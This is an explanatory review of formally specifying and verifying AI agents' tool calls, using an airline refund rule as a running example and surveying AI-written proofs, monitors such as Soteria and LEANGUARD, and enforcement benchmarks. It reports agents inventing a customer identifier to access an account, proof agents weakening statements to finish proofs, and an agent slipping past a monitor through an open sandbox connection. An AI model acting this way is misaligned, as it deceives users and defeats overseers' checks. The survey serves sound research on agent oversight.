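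Language models sometimes write formal rules that are true by definition. Hillel Wayne, a consultant on formal specification, gives an example in *LLMs are bad at vibing specifications* (2026). A project allowed a computer to import data if the data had a signature or the settings accepted unsigned data. The model-written specification then checked that the computer couldn't import data when neither was true. That check only repeats the definition, so it could never reveal a fault in the design. Similarly, an airline would learn nothing if it defined "may cancel" to include having passed a check, and then proved that nobody may cancel without passing it.

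Wayne found the same weakness in almost every AI-written specification he saw. He thinks the valuable properties are subtle ones that fail only after several steps or when several processes interact. He and a client couldn't get Claude to write a good liveness property even with explicit instructions. He noted that experts get much better results from the same models, and warned in March 2026 that his article might be obsolete by June.

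The most obvious failures, specifications that are vacuous because they constrain nothing, now look manageable. Wang and colleagues examined 7,081 model-written specifications whose programs had passed the Verus verifier and found that only 104 (1.5%) were vacuous, even though some of the models were as old as GPT-4o. But a specification can constrain a program and still be wrong. In one task, a program had to return the shortest list in a collection. The specification required a list of the right length but didn't require it to come from the collection, so the program could have returned any list of that length.

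Wang and colleagues checked the specifications for vacuity, ran test cases and tried to prove equivalence to the reference. Overall, only 42.3% passed all three checks. The problem is smaller than that figure suggests, because a solver may fail to prove that two equivalent specifications are equivalent. About 24% of the specifications had a more definite fault, such as a failed test case.

Deliberately altering a correct specification can show how much such tests miss. Wang and colleagues made 943 small changes to specifications they had proved correct, for example by deleting a condition or replacing "greater than zero" with "at least zero". Their test cases caught 771 of the changes, including 334 of the 415 that weakened the requirements on a program's output. An airline could similarly delete one condition from its cancellation rule and check whether the result of any example case changed.

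Moon and Varshney had language models write their specifications. They worried that a model with access to the harness's code would write rules that merely describe what the code already does, so they showed the model only the typed interface and a template of properties while it wrote the safety rule. Once the rule was fixed, a model could see the code and write the rest of the specification and the proof.

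Each specification then had to pass three checks:

- **Resolution.** Dafny must be able to read the specification and find no type errors.
- **Vacuity.** Verification must fail when the pipeline removes the substance of the proof. If an empty proof still works, the specification demands nothing.
- **Discrimination.** Verification must fail when a model plants a plausible mistake in the proof file.

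Moon and Varshney ran the pipeline on two agents, once with the code hidden and once with it visible. For an agent that reads files, hiding the code made little difference. The version written with the code visible contained a few extra details from the code but was not a tautology.

The second agent retrieves documents to answer questions, and the template had no field for the actions that its rule should cover. With the code hidden, the model used an existing field as a substitute, and the resulting rule still constrained the agent. With the code visible, the model left the field empty. A rule about every entry in an empty field is always true, so this one was vacuous, yet it passed all three checks. The flown-flight rule would be vacuous in the same way if it covered every cancellation in a log that the harness never writes to.

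The checks missed this because they test the main part of the proof, not each safety rule that follows from it. Moon and Varshney propose also checking that every field a safety rule mentions has an entry in at least one state the system can reach. Four runs are too few to establish whether hiding the code generally helps, but they show that a specification can pass a vacuity check and still contain a vacuous rule.

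### Comparing several translations

Another way to find errors is to translate the same text more than once and have a solver compare the results. *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification* (An, Bayless and colleagues) describes an Amazon service that does this for chatbot answers. A model first translates a company's policy into logic. When the chatbot answers a question, three models each translate the answer, and the service approves the answer only if the translations agree and it follows from the policy.

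They tested it on 563 question-and-answer pairs about policy documents, three times each. About two thirds of the answers were correct:

| Required agreement | Correct approvals | Wrong approvals | Share of correct answers approved | Share of approvals that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One translation only | 317 | 27 | 28.0% | 92.2% |
| Two of three | 191 | 14 | 16.9% | 93.2% |
| All three | 169 | 10 | 14.9% | 94.4% |

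An and colleagues report 99.4% "soundness" for the strictest setting. They define soundness as the share of all decisions that are not wrong approvals, so a service that approved nothing would score 100%. They report that 94.4% of the service's approvals were correct, but Buliani and colleagues put this figure at over 99% in their guide.

Requiring agreement removed 17 of the 27 wrong approvals, but also 148 of the 317 correct ones. The approvals that remained were only slightly more reliable. One likely reason is that all three translations of an answer relied on the same formal policy, which nobody had reviewed. If the policy was wrong, the translations could agree and still lead to a wrong approval.

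Solvers can compare rules about tool calls in the same way. *MANTRA* (2026), a method for creating compliance tests for agents, starts with two formal versions of a procedure. One describes the conditions that must hold before and after each tool call. The other lists checks, for example that the agent must look up the inventory before it assigns a warehouse picker. A solver searches for a sequence of calls, up to a fixed length, on which the two versions conflict. If it finds one, the sequence shows where they differ, but someone still has to work out which version is wrong.

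When there is only one translation, a second can be made from it for comparison. Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett test this on Texas laws about transport and wildlife in *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*. They translate a rule into logic, translate the logic back into English, and then translate that English into logic again. A solver checks whether the two formal versions are equivalent. If they differ, at least one step went wrong, and the method tries to find and repair it. The first translation may still be wrong even if the versions match, because later steps can repeat an early mistake. For example, if a model drops the flown-flight condition at the start, the condition will be missing from both the English version and the second formula.

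A proof can confirm part of the translation. In *interwhen* (2026), a model turns each customer-service rule into a specification, then writes a checking program in Lean and a proof that the program matches the specification. The proof rules out mistakes in turning the specification into a program, but not in turning the English rule into a specification. For example, one rule in the retail tasks of *τ²-Bench* requires refunds for cancelled orders to go back to the original payment source. If the specification allowed a refund to any of the customer's cards, the program would allow it too.

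### Showing the rules to a person

The remaining option is to ask someone who knows the policy. Airline managers can judge examples, even though few can review formulas. Amazon's service uses a solver to generate cases from the formal policy, with the policy's verdict on each. If the airline's formal cancellation rule had lost its "otherwise", a manager who saw a half-flown business-class trip marked as cancellable would probably notice the mistake. The service can also display rules in structured English, generated from fixed templates so that no model can introduce new errors.

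Readable summaries can help people review policies. Vatsa, Hall and Eiers (2025), in *Neurosymbolic Characterization for Reliable Access Control Policy Analysis*, built a tool that calculates which requests a policy permits and uses a language model to simplify the description. If the simplified description is too inaccurate, the tool shows the exact one instead. In a study of people reviewing policy changes, the tool raised accuracy on the hardest part of the task from 39% to 93%.

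An and colleagues tried human review on the refund policy of Ryanair, a European airline. The model had translated one sentence into a rule denying refunds to passengers who didn't take a flight that operated. Another rule gave a refund to anyone the airline had refused to board. These rules contradict each other when someone is refused boarding and the flight then leaves, so the solver reported that this situation was impossible. The policy lists such cases as exceptions in a different section, but the model had not linked the two sections.

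Several hours of work on the formal policy reduced wrong approvals from two to zero on a set of 62 test statements and raised correct approvals from 11 to 20 out of 44. The reviewers used some of the tests while revising the policy, and only about a third of the tests were new, so the improvement may be smaller on other questions. Longer documents would take much more work. The service produced 1,467 rules from one 274-page document.

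The review also found questions that the text doesn't answer. Passengers "may be entitled" to a refund if their departure is delayed by at least five hours, but the policy doesn't specify whether this includes passengers who waited and took the flight. A model can translate either reading correctly, but the airline has to choose between them.

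## Has proof become cheap enough?

Once an airline has settled what its rules mean, someone still has to prove that the software follows them, and until recently this usually took years of expert work. In 2009, the seL4 kernel had 8,700 lines of C, and verifying them had taken 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof, or about half a working day per line of code, according to Kleppmann's *Prediction* (2025). The proofs for the CompCert compiler are eight times as long as the compiler, according to Dafny's *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (2025). Kleppmann argues that for most software, the bugs cost less than the proofs that would have prevented them. Two projects from late 2026 suggest that this is changing.

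### From fuzz tests to proofs

Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes work with Theorem, a formal methods company. The two companies had Claude prove certain security properties of the compiled code from 123 open-source libraries.

All of the libraries belong to OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that looks for bugs by fuzzing, which means running a program on huge numbers of generated inputs and watching for crashes. Each library therefore came with small test programs that pass an input to the library's functions. Anthropic and Theorem turned these tests into specifications, which require that no possible input can crash the program, not just the inputs a fuzzer tried.

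EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) gives the exact property, which is that for any input under 64 MB, the program exits normally, without a crash, a memory-safety error or a failed assertion. One example of a memory-safety error is writing outside the memory set aside for some data, which attackers can often exploit. An assertion is a check a programmer has put in the code.

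Claude wrote the proofs for Rocq, a proof checker, in a few weeks. OpenNET (2026), a Russian technology news site, reports that they total about 180 million lines. A program of 18,000 machine instructions took about 600,000 of those lines, or about 33 per instruction. The seL4 proof needed 23 lines per line of C. One line of C usually becomes several instructions, so the proofs haven't become shorter, but a model now writes them.

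The work also uncovered hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, according to OpenNET, and Claude prepared fixes. One of the bugs was a buffer overflow in libexpat, a library for reading XML files.

The guarantee covers 239 entry points, not everything the libraries can do. The proofs apply to a single-threaded program with a fixed memory budget, running on a model of Linux and of a RISC-V processor. Anthropic acknowledges that most people run these libraries on x86 or ARM processors, with a different standard library. Claude also failed to prove the property for some of the programs it tried.

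### Signal's encryption, down to the machine code

Crash-free code can still leak secrets. In November 2026, Google DeepMind published proofs about the secrecy of messages in Signal, a messaging app whose encryption protocol other services also use. Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026), in *AlphaProof Code*, describe the method:

1. Researchers and AI models wrote Signal's security goals as specifications in Lean, and people reviewed every one.
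2. A formal description of the ARM processor's instructions gave the compiled code an exact meaning.
3. Agents wrote the proofs, and the system accepted a proof only if Lean's checker confirmed it against the approved specification.

The result was ten theorems, which VPNLab's *DeepMind AI formally verifies Signal's encryption code* (2026) explains for general readers. One establishes forward secrecy, meaning earlier messages stay safe if a key leaks later. Another establishes post-compromise security, meaning protection returns after someone temporarily hacks a device.

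Chaudhuri and colleagues count about 6.5 million lines of proof, although the company's announcement, *Formal Verification of Signal’s Protocol with Gemini* (Kohli and Chaudhuri, 2026), gives "over three million". The proofs depend on about 26,000 lines of specifications and processor description that people have to trust. The project took four weeks.

The agents found no new flaws in the code they covered. Specifications too weak to rule anything out could also have produced this result, so the team put two long-fixed bugs back into test copies. In both cases, the agents proved that the altered code was insecure.

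EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026) points out that the proofs cover a small command-line program linked to Signal's library. They exclude group chats, the phone apps, key generation and leaks through timing or power use, and they assume the underlying cryptography is sound. Four weeks of calendar time is also a poor guide to the cost, because a company can run many agents at once. VPNLab reports that Google called the approach computationally demanding, and that Chaudhuri saw "a long distance to go" before it could cover all software.

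### Why these properties were easy to state

"Never crashes" means the same thing for a library that reads XML as for one that decompresses files, so nobody had to formalise what each of the 123 libraries was for. But the property is weak. A useless XML library that returned an empty document for every file would satisfy it.

Signal's properties are specific to messaging, but cryptographers had spent decades defining them. Cryptographic code also tends to have a published standard to compare it with. Microsoft's *Verifying Rust cryptography in SymCrypt, from standards to code* starts from such a standard, and *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers* (Klaus, Conejero and Tolmach, 2026) takes its targets from existing libraries of formal specifications. People still make mistakes when they formalise a standard. Symbolic Software (2026), in a public dispute with the makers of a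 verified cryptographic library, reported two errors in the library's mathematical specification.

"The library does what its users want" has hardly any of the qualities Dodds attributes to a good specification. As with PDF readers, people could disagree about whether an XML library should repair a faulty file, and no existing test settles the question for everyone.

The flown-flight rule is closer to "never crashes", since it forbids one event regardless of what the passenger wanted. The code that enforces it is far smaller than Signal's library, and the main proof has only five cases, so an airline could probably afford that proof today.

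### Checking a permission file in seconds

Solvers can produce some useful proofs automatically. For example, whoever edits an agent's permission file needs to know whether the new version allows any request that the old one refused, and a solver can check this directly. NVIDIA's policy prover, released in September 2026 for its agent software OpenShell, applies this idea to agents. Amazon had already been checking cloud permissions with solvers for years.

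Suppose the airline's file has three rules, and a rule that forbids a request overrides any rule that permits it:

1. Permit refunds of up to $500.
2. Permit any refund that a supervisor has approved.
3. Forbid refunds on reservations with a flown flight.

An employee wants to tighten the file. The new version lowers the limit to $300, moves the flown-flight condition into rule 1 and deletes rule 3:

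1. Permit refunds of up to $300 if no flight has flown.
2. Permit any refund that a supervisor has approved.

Let a be the amount in dollars, s mean that a supervisor has approved the refund, and f mean that a flight has flown. The two files then become:

Old: (a ≤ 500 ∨ s) ∧ ¬f

New: (a ≤ 300 ∧ ¬f) ∨ s

The solver looks for values that make New true and Old false. A refund of up to $300 on an unflown reservation doesn't qualify, because the old file permits it too. An approved refund does qualify if a flight has flown. The solver might return a = 200, with s and f both true. The employee has accidentally allowed supervisors to approve refunds on flown trips.

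If the employee adds "if no flight has flown" to rule 2, the solver proves that no such request exists for any amount, without trying the amounts one by one.

Such checks usually take seconds at most because the file has no loops and each request consists of a few values. A program with a loop may run for any number of steps, so its proof needs a statement that stays true on every pass, and finding one can be hard. The comparison finds only differences between the two files, so it misses any bad request that both allow. It also cannot show whether refunds on flown trips were a mistake or the purpose of the edit.

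### Has the bottleneck moved to specification?

Kleppmann predicted in December 2025 that once AI had automated proof, the challenge would be to define the specification correctly. Nine months later, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) wrote in *The proof is in the spec* that the bottleneck had already moved from proof to specification, including the choice of model and assumptions. They work at Runtime Verification, a company that verifies software for clients. Dodds's comparison of compilers and browsers implies something similar, since easier proofs help only where a specification exists.

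Reports of how people spend their time mostly support the claim. In Succinct's *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude*, most of the human work went into statements and definitions, which people reviewed over dozens of rounds. In July 2025, Category Labs' blockchain team spent four person-weeks proving by hand that every accepted transaction can pay its fees. By the time of *finding bugs that frontier models miss*, the team thought agents might do more than 95% of that proof. *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It*, from Dodds's company Galois, is more cautious. It describes a model that completed many hard steps but still needed a human "project manager".

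The Anthropic project is a partial counterexample. Its specifications took little work to write because the tests already existed, but proof was still the obstacle for some programs. The company is publishing specifications for programs that Claude couldn't prove correct.

A third task, describing the system accurately, can also be the hard part. Tolmach and Klaus cite an experiment in which researchers asked Claude for a formal model of how Etcd, a distributed database, keeps its copies in agreement. Claude largely reproduced the model from the original paper on the algorithm Etcd uses. That model passed every check but bore little resemblance to Etcd's code. Across leading AI models, such descriptions scored nearly 100% on syntax but only about 46% on matching the code. Anthropic and DeepMind avoided this problem by starting from the compiled program.

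Making proofs easier to produce can even make specifications worse. Tolmach and Klaus warn that an agent rewarded for finishing a proof has an incentive to weaken the statement. In one of their examples, a model had to formalise the deliberately wrong step that if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51 (the correct value is 45). The model declared x to be a natural number, but no natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5. Anything follows from an impossible assumption, so the false step became provable.

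Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, adds that people used to trust the label "formally verified" partly because the work was so demanding that researchers with a reputation to protect were unlikely to spend years on a trivial property. With agents writing the proofs, the label no longer gives that assurance, and Keles wants every announcement of formal verification to list what the proof covers and what it assumes.

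For rules about tool calls, the claim seems largely right. Each set of rules took He and colleagues hours, while their monitor can check a call without any proof. Kleppmann would still count this as progress, because writing a specification is much quicker than writing a proof by hand. That comparison applies only to rules that somebody knows how to specify, which for now excludes the airline's compensation rule.

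### Proofs that are still expensive

Programs that run at the same time are still difficult to verify. Two programs of ten steps each can interleave in 184,756 ways, and a proof has to cover them all. Tolmach and Klaus give the example of a queue that several programs share. Proving that it works first requires deciding whether it must preserve order, whether memory can run out, and which operations happen in one indivisible step. An airline faces the same kind of problem if one program records a takeoff after another has checked whether the flight has flown but before it makes the cancellation. Anthropic's proofs cover only single-threaded programs.

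Large codebases that keep changing take a lot of work to verify for a different reason. In *Formalizing CPython*, Andrews and Zhang (2026) used Claude Opus 5.5 to translate the standard Python interpreter into Lean, function by function. Python has no precise written definition, so the translation describes what the interpreter does, whether or not anyone intended it. Its 613,318 lines cover 16% of one version. The project also produced 418 bug reports, about 55 of them for faults that can crash the interpreter or corrupt memory. Moon and Varshney's verified harness runs as Python code, so it depends on an interpreter like this one.

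Each new version may also need new proofs. According to a June 2026 talk from the Lean project, small code edits used to break solver-based proofs of whole programs. Agents can repair proofs, but the developers have to pay for repairs with every release.

Common processors are harder to model than the RISC-V design that Anthropic used. In *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, Leip (2026) compares two versions of a routine that checks whether two pieces of text are equal. The simple RISC-V version has 14 instructions, while the x86 version that Leip's team had to handle has 316. The team proved a security property for complete runs of one x86 program, assuming that the processor matches the one in their test machine. Such proofs also assume that the chip does what its formal description says. Verifying the chip's design is a separate job, though Keles mentions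 a start-up, Harmonic, that has begun to use AI for it.

Proofs have become easier to produce, but so far this has helped least with neural networks. No part of a language model corresponds to a rule, so even an agent that writes millions of lines of proof has no obvious place to start.

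## Can an agent bound by formal rules still do its job?

An airline agent that refused every request would never cancel a flown reservation, and the proof would be short. But the airline also wants its passengers served, so a fair test has to count both compliance and completed tasks. Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026), in *The Verifier Tax*, do this with the safe success rate:

safe success rate = (1/n) · Σ rᵢ · (1 − vᵢ)

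Here n is the number of tasks, rᵢ is 1 if task i ended with the right result and 0 otherwise, and vᵢ is 1 if the agent broke at least one rule during task i and 0 otherwise. An agent that completes 60 of 100 tasks but breaks a rule in 20 of those 60 has a success rate of 60% and a safe success rate of 40%. Published safe success rates for agents under enforcement range from 0% to 90%, largely because researchers have enforced and counted different things.

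### How Soteria plans a task

The highest figures come from *Soteria*, which He and colleagues developed at Princeton University and the data company Snowflake. It gives the agent a verified plan as well as a monitor.

The preparation happens once for each field of work and produces two kinds of specification. A tool contract covers a single call, with a precondition that the arguments must meet and a postcondition that the result must meet. For example, a payment tool's contract may require a positive amount and guarantee a confirmation number. Rules over traces, such as the flown-flight formula, cover how calls relate to each other. Some track where a value came from. For example, a rule may say that a refund amount must derive from an earlier lookup of the same reservation.

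When a passenger makes a request, the agent writes its plan as a guarded transition system, which is a flowchart with an exact meaning. Its states are the stages of the task. Each transition from one state to the next makes at most one tool call, and yes-or-no conditions called guards determine which transition the agent takes. Plans can't contain loops, but they can call ready-made sub-plans for standard procedures such as refunds.

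*Soteria* then generates statements about the plan for Dafny to prove:

- **Contracts.** Whenever the plan reaches a tool call, the facts established so far must imply the tool's precondition.
- **Progress.** Every state must be reachable, and at least one guard must hold in each, so the plan can't get stuck.
- **Rules.** Every path to an end state must satisfy every formula.

The established facts come from the guards and from the postconditions of earlier calls. To express the rules, *Soteria* numbers the steps, keeps a log for each tool that a formula mentions, and records which results each variable depends on. This bookkeeping exists only in the proof. With it, "earlier in the trace" becomes a comparison between two step numbers.

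If a proof fails, the agent sees which check failed and revises the plan, up to eight times. If no version passes every check, the agent uses the best partly verified plan, so *Soteria* still needs the monitor.

### How Dafny rejects the faulty plan

The faulty plan for RES123, which cancels without checking for flown flights, has these states:

| State | What the plan does | What the proof records |
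|---|---|---|
| `LOOKUP` | Calls `Get-Resv` | The reservation's details |
| `CHECK_AGE` | Calls `Hours-Diff` | The hours since booking |
| `CHECK_RULES` | Goes to `DO_CANCEL` if the hours are 24 or fewer, otherwise to `NOT_PERMITTED` | Which condition held |
| `DO_CANCEL` | Calls `Cancel-Resv`, then goes to `DONE` | One entry in the cancellation log |

`DONE` and `NOT_PERMITTED` are the end states. The plan can't get stuck at `CHECK_RULES`, because the number of hours is either at most 24 or more than 24, and the guards cover both cases. At each end state, Dafny must also prove the flown-flight rule: every `Cancel-Resv` entry in the logs must have a `No-Flown` entry with an earlier step number, the same reservation number and the result "true".

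At `NOT_PERMITTED`, the cancellation log is empty, so the rule holds. At `DONE`, the cancellation log has one entry but the `No-Flown` log has none, because the plan never calls that tool. The rule fails there, so Dafny reports an error, and *Soteria* rejects the plan and reports which formula failed.

The repaired plan must call `No-Flown` and continue towards cancellation only if the answer is "true". If it made the call but cancelled regardless of the answer, the log on one path would contain only "false", and the proof would fail again.

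While the agent works, it sees the plan as a flowchart that shrinks as results arrive. It can make calls outside the plan if the monitor allows them. For example, if the passenger asks about a second reservation just before the cancellation, the agent can look it up. A strict mode allows only the calls in the plan and would block this harmless lookup. In either mode, *Soteria* stops the run if a tool's result breaks its postcondition, because the proof relied on that contract.

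### Results on 207 tasks

He and colleagues tested *Soteria* on 50 airline and 114 retail tasks from *τ²-Bench*, and on 43 tasks from Toolathlon, a benchmark of long jobs involving files, documents and command lines. They compared it with no enforcement, a language model that judges each call, and two rule-based monitors. The table shows the safe success rate of the best alternative, followed by that of *Soteria*:

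| Model | Airline | Retail | Toolathlon |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 50.0% → 60.0% | 20.2% → 35.1% | 2.3% → 11.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 36.0% → 62.0% | 38.6% → 45.6% | 2.3% → 16.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 30.0% → 70.0% | 31.6% → 56.1% | 4.7% → 9.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 56.0% → 88.0% | 46.5% → 90.4% | 11.6% → 18.6% |

With *Soteria*, conformance was 100% throughout, meaning that no agent broke a rule on any task. No alternative exceeded 93%.

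Without enforcement, Opus completed 13 of the 43 Toolathlon tasks, five of them without breaking a rule. With *Soteria*, it completed eight, all without a violation. Whether that is an improvement depends on the rules. Several require good working habits, such as listing a folder before writing a file and reading the file back, so someone who just wanted the files might prefer 13 completed tasks to eight.

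Most of the results come from a single attempt at each task. He and colleagues repeated the airline test five times with GPT-5.4-mini, allowing three plan revisions instead of eight. *Soteria* averaged 50.8%, compared with 48.0% for AgentSpec, a rule-based monitor, and 35.2% without enforcement. The confidence intervals of *Soteria* and AgentSpec overlap, so *Soteria* may not be better than a good monitor for this model. *Soteria* also costs more in conversations, because the agent writes a new plan at every turn. The average airline task with Opus cost $0.80 under *Soteria* and $0.32 without enforcement.

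### What the plan and the monitor each contribute

To separate the effects, He and colleagues added the parts of *Soteria* one at a time on the airline tasks:

| Configuration | Violations, GPT-5.4-mini | Safe success | Violations, Gemini 3 Flash | Safe success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unverified plan | 13 | 44% | 27 | 32% |
| With verification | 10 | 46% | 24 | 32% |
| With sub-plans as well | 12 | 50% | 22 | 38% |
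| With the monitor as well | 0 | 60% | 0 | 62% |

Verifying the plans removed only three violations for each model, and the monitor removed the rest. Failed proofs are probably not the main reason verification removed so few, because GPT-5.4-mini with sub-plans produced a fully verified plan at 65 of 68 planning turns. More likely, the agent often departed from its plan.

The plans were more useful for getting the work done. On retail tasks that called for a change to an order, Opus made the expected type of change 57% of the time without enforcement and every time with a plan. Without enforcement, it handed the customer to a human instead in 23 tasks, once after 11 calls that had gathered everything it needed for an exchange. Much of the retail gain therefore seems to come from good instructions, which an airline or shop could give its agent without any proof.

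Verified plans can also cover rules that a monitor can't enforce by blocking calls. If an agent must read a file back after writing it, Dafny can check that every successful path through the plan includes that step.

### Conformance to the formulas and to the policy

*Soteria* uses 24 formulas for the airline, 33 for retail and 41 for Toolathlon. They took a few hours per set and needed later corrections. The paper counts violations with the same formulas that the monitor enforces. For a rule that forbids a call, the design therefore guarantees 100% measured conformance, even if the formula were wrong.

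One of the published airline formulas allows a cancellation if the passenger has insurance, but the airline's policy also requires the insurance to cover the reason. An agent could cancel an insured booking because the passenger had changed their mind, and the run would still count as fully conformant. Another published formula allows compensation of either $100 or $50 per passenger. The policy reserves $100 for cancelled flights, but the formula would also allow it for a delay.

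Some violations have remained when researchers checked compliance against rules other than the ones they enforced. Yu and colleagues enforced rules that a language model had extracted from the policy, then counted violations using a separate set of reference rules. The share of data-changing calls that broke the reference rules fell from 66.3% to 2.6% on airline tasks and from 30.8% to 6.9% on retail tasks.

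*LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) checked every call against 45 rules written in Lean. No call that those rules forbid went through. A language model also judged each run against the full written policy, including the parts that nobody had formalised, and flagged 9.7% of runs without enforcement and 5.6% with it. These figures are approximate because the judge makes mistakes.

### Task success with and without coded rules

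Hong and colleagues tested a simpler approach, with no plans and no solver. They ran agents with ordinary tools, then with versions of the same tools that return an error if a call breaks a rule. For the airline and in-car tasks, the ordinary tools came with the benchmark. For the medical records, Hong and colleagues built eight typed tools of their own. The checks eliminated the violations they covered, and agents also completed more tasks with them:

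| Tasks | Model | Completed without checks | Completed with checks | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 airline | GPT-4o | 36% | 48% | 0.18 |
| 50 airline | GPT-5 | 68% | 70% | 1.00 |
| 100 in-car | GPT-5 | 59% | 72% | below 0.01 |
| 300 medical records | GPT-5 | 59% | 67% | below 0.01 |

The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the checks had no effect. The airline differences could easily be due to chance, but the other two probably aren't. In the medical benchmark's original design, the agent composes its own web requests instead of using typed tools. It completed 64% of the tasks that way, which isn't significantly different from 67%.

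Blocking calls can raise success partly because of how the benchmark is built. *PolicyGuard* (2026) divides the 50 airline tasks into 24 where the agent should refuse and 26 where it should change something. On the first 24, blocking the forbidden change keeps the database correct, which is most of what the benchmark checks. A wrongful change can also make a task impossible to complete afterwards, according to *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026). In that paper, as cited by Yu and colleagues, four hand-written checks raised GPT-4o-mini's success on airline tasks from 29.6% to 42.0%. However, *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) tested enforcement checks on *τ²-Bench* and found no significant effect. An airline whose passengers rarely ask for forbidden changes would probably gain less than these benchmarks suggest.

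After reading the traces, Hong and colleagues suggested another reason, which is that the agent learns from the error message which rule it broke and can try something else. Sankar and colleagues tested this directly with five open models from the Qwen family. The models completed 72.7% of tasks without enforcement, 68.9% when a blocked call returned only a refusal, and 70.9% when it also returned the broken rule and a hint. Feedback therefore recovered about half of the loss but didn't improve on the result without enforcement. Four of the models did better with feedback, but the largest did worse.

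When the rules block an agent's call, software can sometimes find a permitted one. Suppose an account has spent 60 units of a 100-unit budget and the agent tries to spend 70. If the task allows a smaller amount, Sankar and colleagues' search can propose 40 and prove that the rules permit it. The search found a permitted alternative for 88 of 252 recorded refusals caused by a wrong argument, typically within two milliseconds. Their monitor doesn't yet use the search during live runs.

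### The verifier tax

Sah and colleagues reported much worse results. They ran two small open models, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B, on *τ-bench* tasks in three set-ups, for a total of 2,970 runs. In the first, the model called tools directly. In the second, the same model also planned each step and verified each proposed call. The third added rules from the policy to the verifier's instructions. The verifier stopped up to 94% of forbidden proposals, but in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly.

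Dantas and colleagues call this the most consequential single-study finding in their review, and they summarise it as a claim that enforcement reduces the safe success rate. The original results don't support that summary:

| Model and tasks | Success, no verifier | Safe success | Success, verifier with policy rules | Safe success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 22.7% | 0.0% | 23.3% | 0.0% |
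| GPT-OSS-20B, retail | 21.2% | 0.0% | 21.5% | 0.6% |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | 28.7% | 0.7% | 25.3% | 4.7% |
| GLM-4-9B, retail | 4.9% | 2.6% | 5.5% | 2.9% |

Safe success was already near zero without a verifier, and adding one raised it slightly in three of the four cases. The "tax" in the title refers to longer conversations and more computing. Set-ups with a verifier processed 2.0 to 2.8 times as much text as those without. Blocked calls reduced task completion only slightly. Among runs with a verifier, 21.3% succeeded when no call was rejected and no tool returned an error, and 18.7% succeeded when the only problems were rejections.

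The verifier stopped 94% of forbidden proposals, yet almost no run was safe, apparently because the verifier and the final count used different rules. A separate program counted the violations, and by far the most common one in GPT-OSS-20B's retail runs was an invented identifier. In one run, a customer hesitated to share personal details, so the agent searched for "John Doe" with the postcode 12345. The test database accepted the search and gave the agent access to an account. The program counts such inventions as violations, but Sah and colleagues had instructed the verifier to approve every tool that searches for a customer.

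### Why the results differ

The main studies differ in almost every part of their design:

| Study | Models | What decides on a call | What the agent gets after a block | How violations are counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| He and colleagues | Four commercial models | Formulas over the trace | The broken rule and the rest of its plan | With the enforced formulas |
| Hong and colleagues | GPT-4o and GPT-5 | Code in the tools | An error message that explains the rule | With the enforced rules |
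| Sankar and colleagues | Five Qwen models | Rules in Lean | A bare refusal, or the rule and a hint | With the enforced rules, and by a model as judge |
| Sah and colleagues | Two small open models | The agent's own model in a second role | The verifier's criticism | With a separate program |

Weak models explain part of the gap, since GLM-4-9B completed only about one retail task in twenty even without a verifier. But size can't be the whole explanation, because Sankar and colleagues' smallest model, with 0.8 billion parameters, completed 48.9% of its tasks without enforcement and 45.3% with enforcement and feedback. Those tests used a newer version of the benchmark.

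Sah and colleagues' agents received a reason for each rejection, so a lack of feedback doesn't explain the gap either. But the reason came from the same model that had made the mistake, so it may have been less reliable than a coded error message. After three rejections in a row, the harness let the last proposal through, but this happened in only 28 runs.

The rules and the method of counting violations probably matter most. Sah and colleagues propose checking in code that every identifier in a tool call appeared in an earlier tool result. This would stop the invented identifiers without relying on a model's judgment, but it would need an exception for details the customer supplies.

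Enforcement can also stop an agent from doing its job if the rules permit too little. In another test by Sankar and colleagues, the agents were allowed to read data but not change anything. The success rate of direct attacks fell from 57.9% to 5.9%, but success on ordinary tasks also fell, from 53.1% to 12.5%. The agents did as well as before only in telecom, where the ordinary tasks required no changes.

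A badly translated rule can be just as restrictive. Yu and colleagues describe a model that turned "authenticate the user before any action" into a rule that blocked every tool until the user was authenticated, including the two tools that do the authenticating. A harness could provably enforce this rule, but the agent would be unable to help any customer. Simple automatic checks repaired or rejected 37% of the candidate airline rules and 13% of the retail ones for structural faults like this.

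### How strong the evidence is

Dantas and colleagues used GRADE, a system from medicine, to rate the evidence for nine main claims. They gave the lowest rating, "very low", to both the verifier tax and the claim that monitors can achieve 100% conformance, meaning further studies are likely to find substantially different figures. Each claim rested on only one or two studies in narrow, simulated settings. The review also has weaknesses, since one person selected the studies and a later check found 11 relevant records missing.

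The systematic search ended in May 2026, before *Soteria* and *LEANGUARD* appeared. The low rating for conformance seems too harsh if the claim is only that a correct monitor blocks every forbidden call, since that follows from how the monitor works. Task success is much less certain. It depends on the model, the rules and how often customers ask for something forbidden, and all four groups measured it with simulated users.

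## What can still go wrong when the proof is correct?

Even when a monitor correctly blocks every forbidden call, an airline's AI agent can still cancel trips by mistake and refund passengers twice. *Reality Is the Final Verifier* (Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) traces such failures to two gaps. The intent gap, which the paper calls the requirement gap, is the difference between what people want and what the written specification requires. The model gap is the difference between the conditions a proof assumes and those the software meets in use. A proof takes the specification and the assumed conditions as given, so it can't close either gap.

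### Effects outside the interface

Proofs about a harness assume that every effect passes through its typed actions. Suppose the airline lets its agent run small calculations, such as dividing a fare among four people, in a sandbox that is supposed to have no network access. The formal model assumes that these calculations have no outside effect. If someone has left a connection open from the sandbox to the booking database, the agent can cancel RES123 without calling `Cancel-Resv`. The trace shows only a calculation, so it still satisfies the flown-flight rule.

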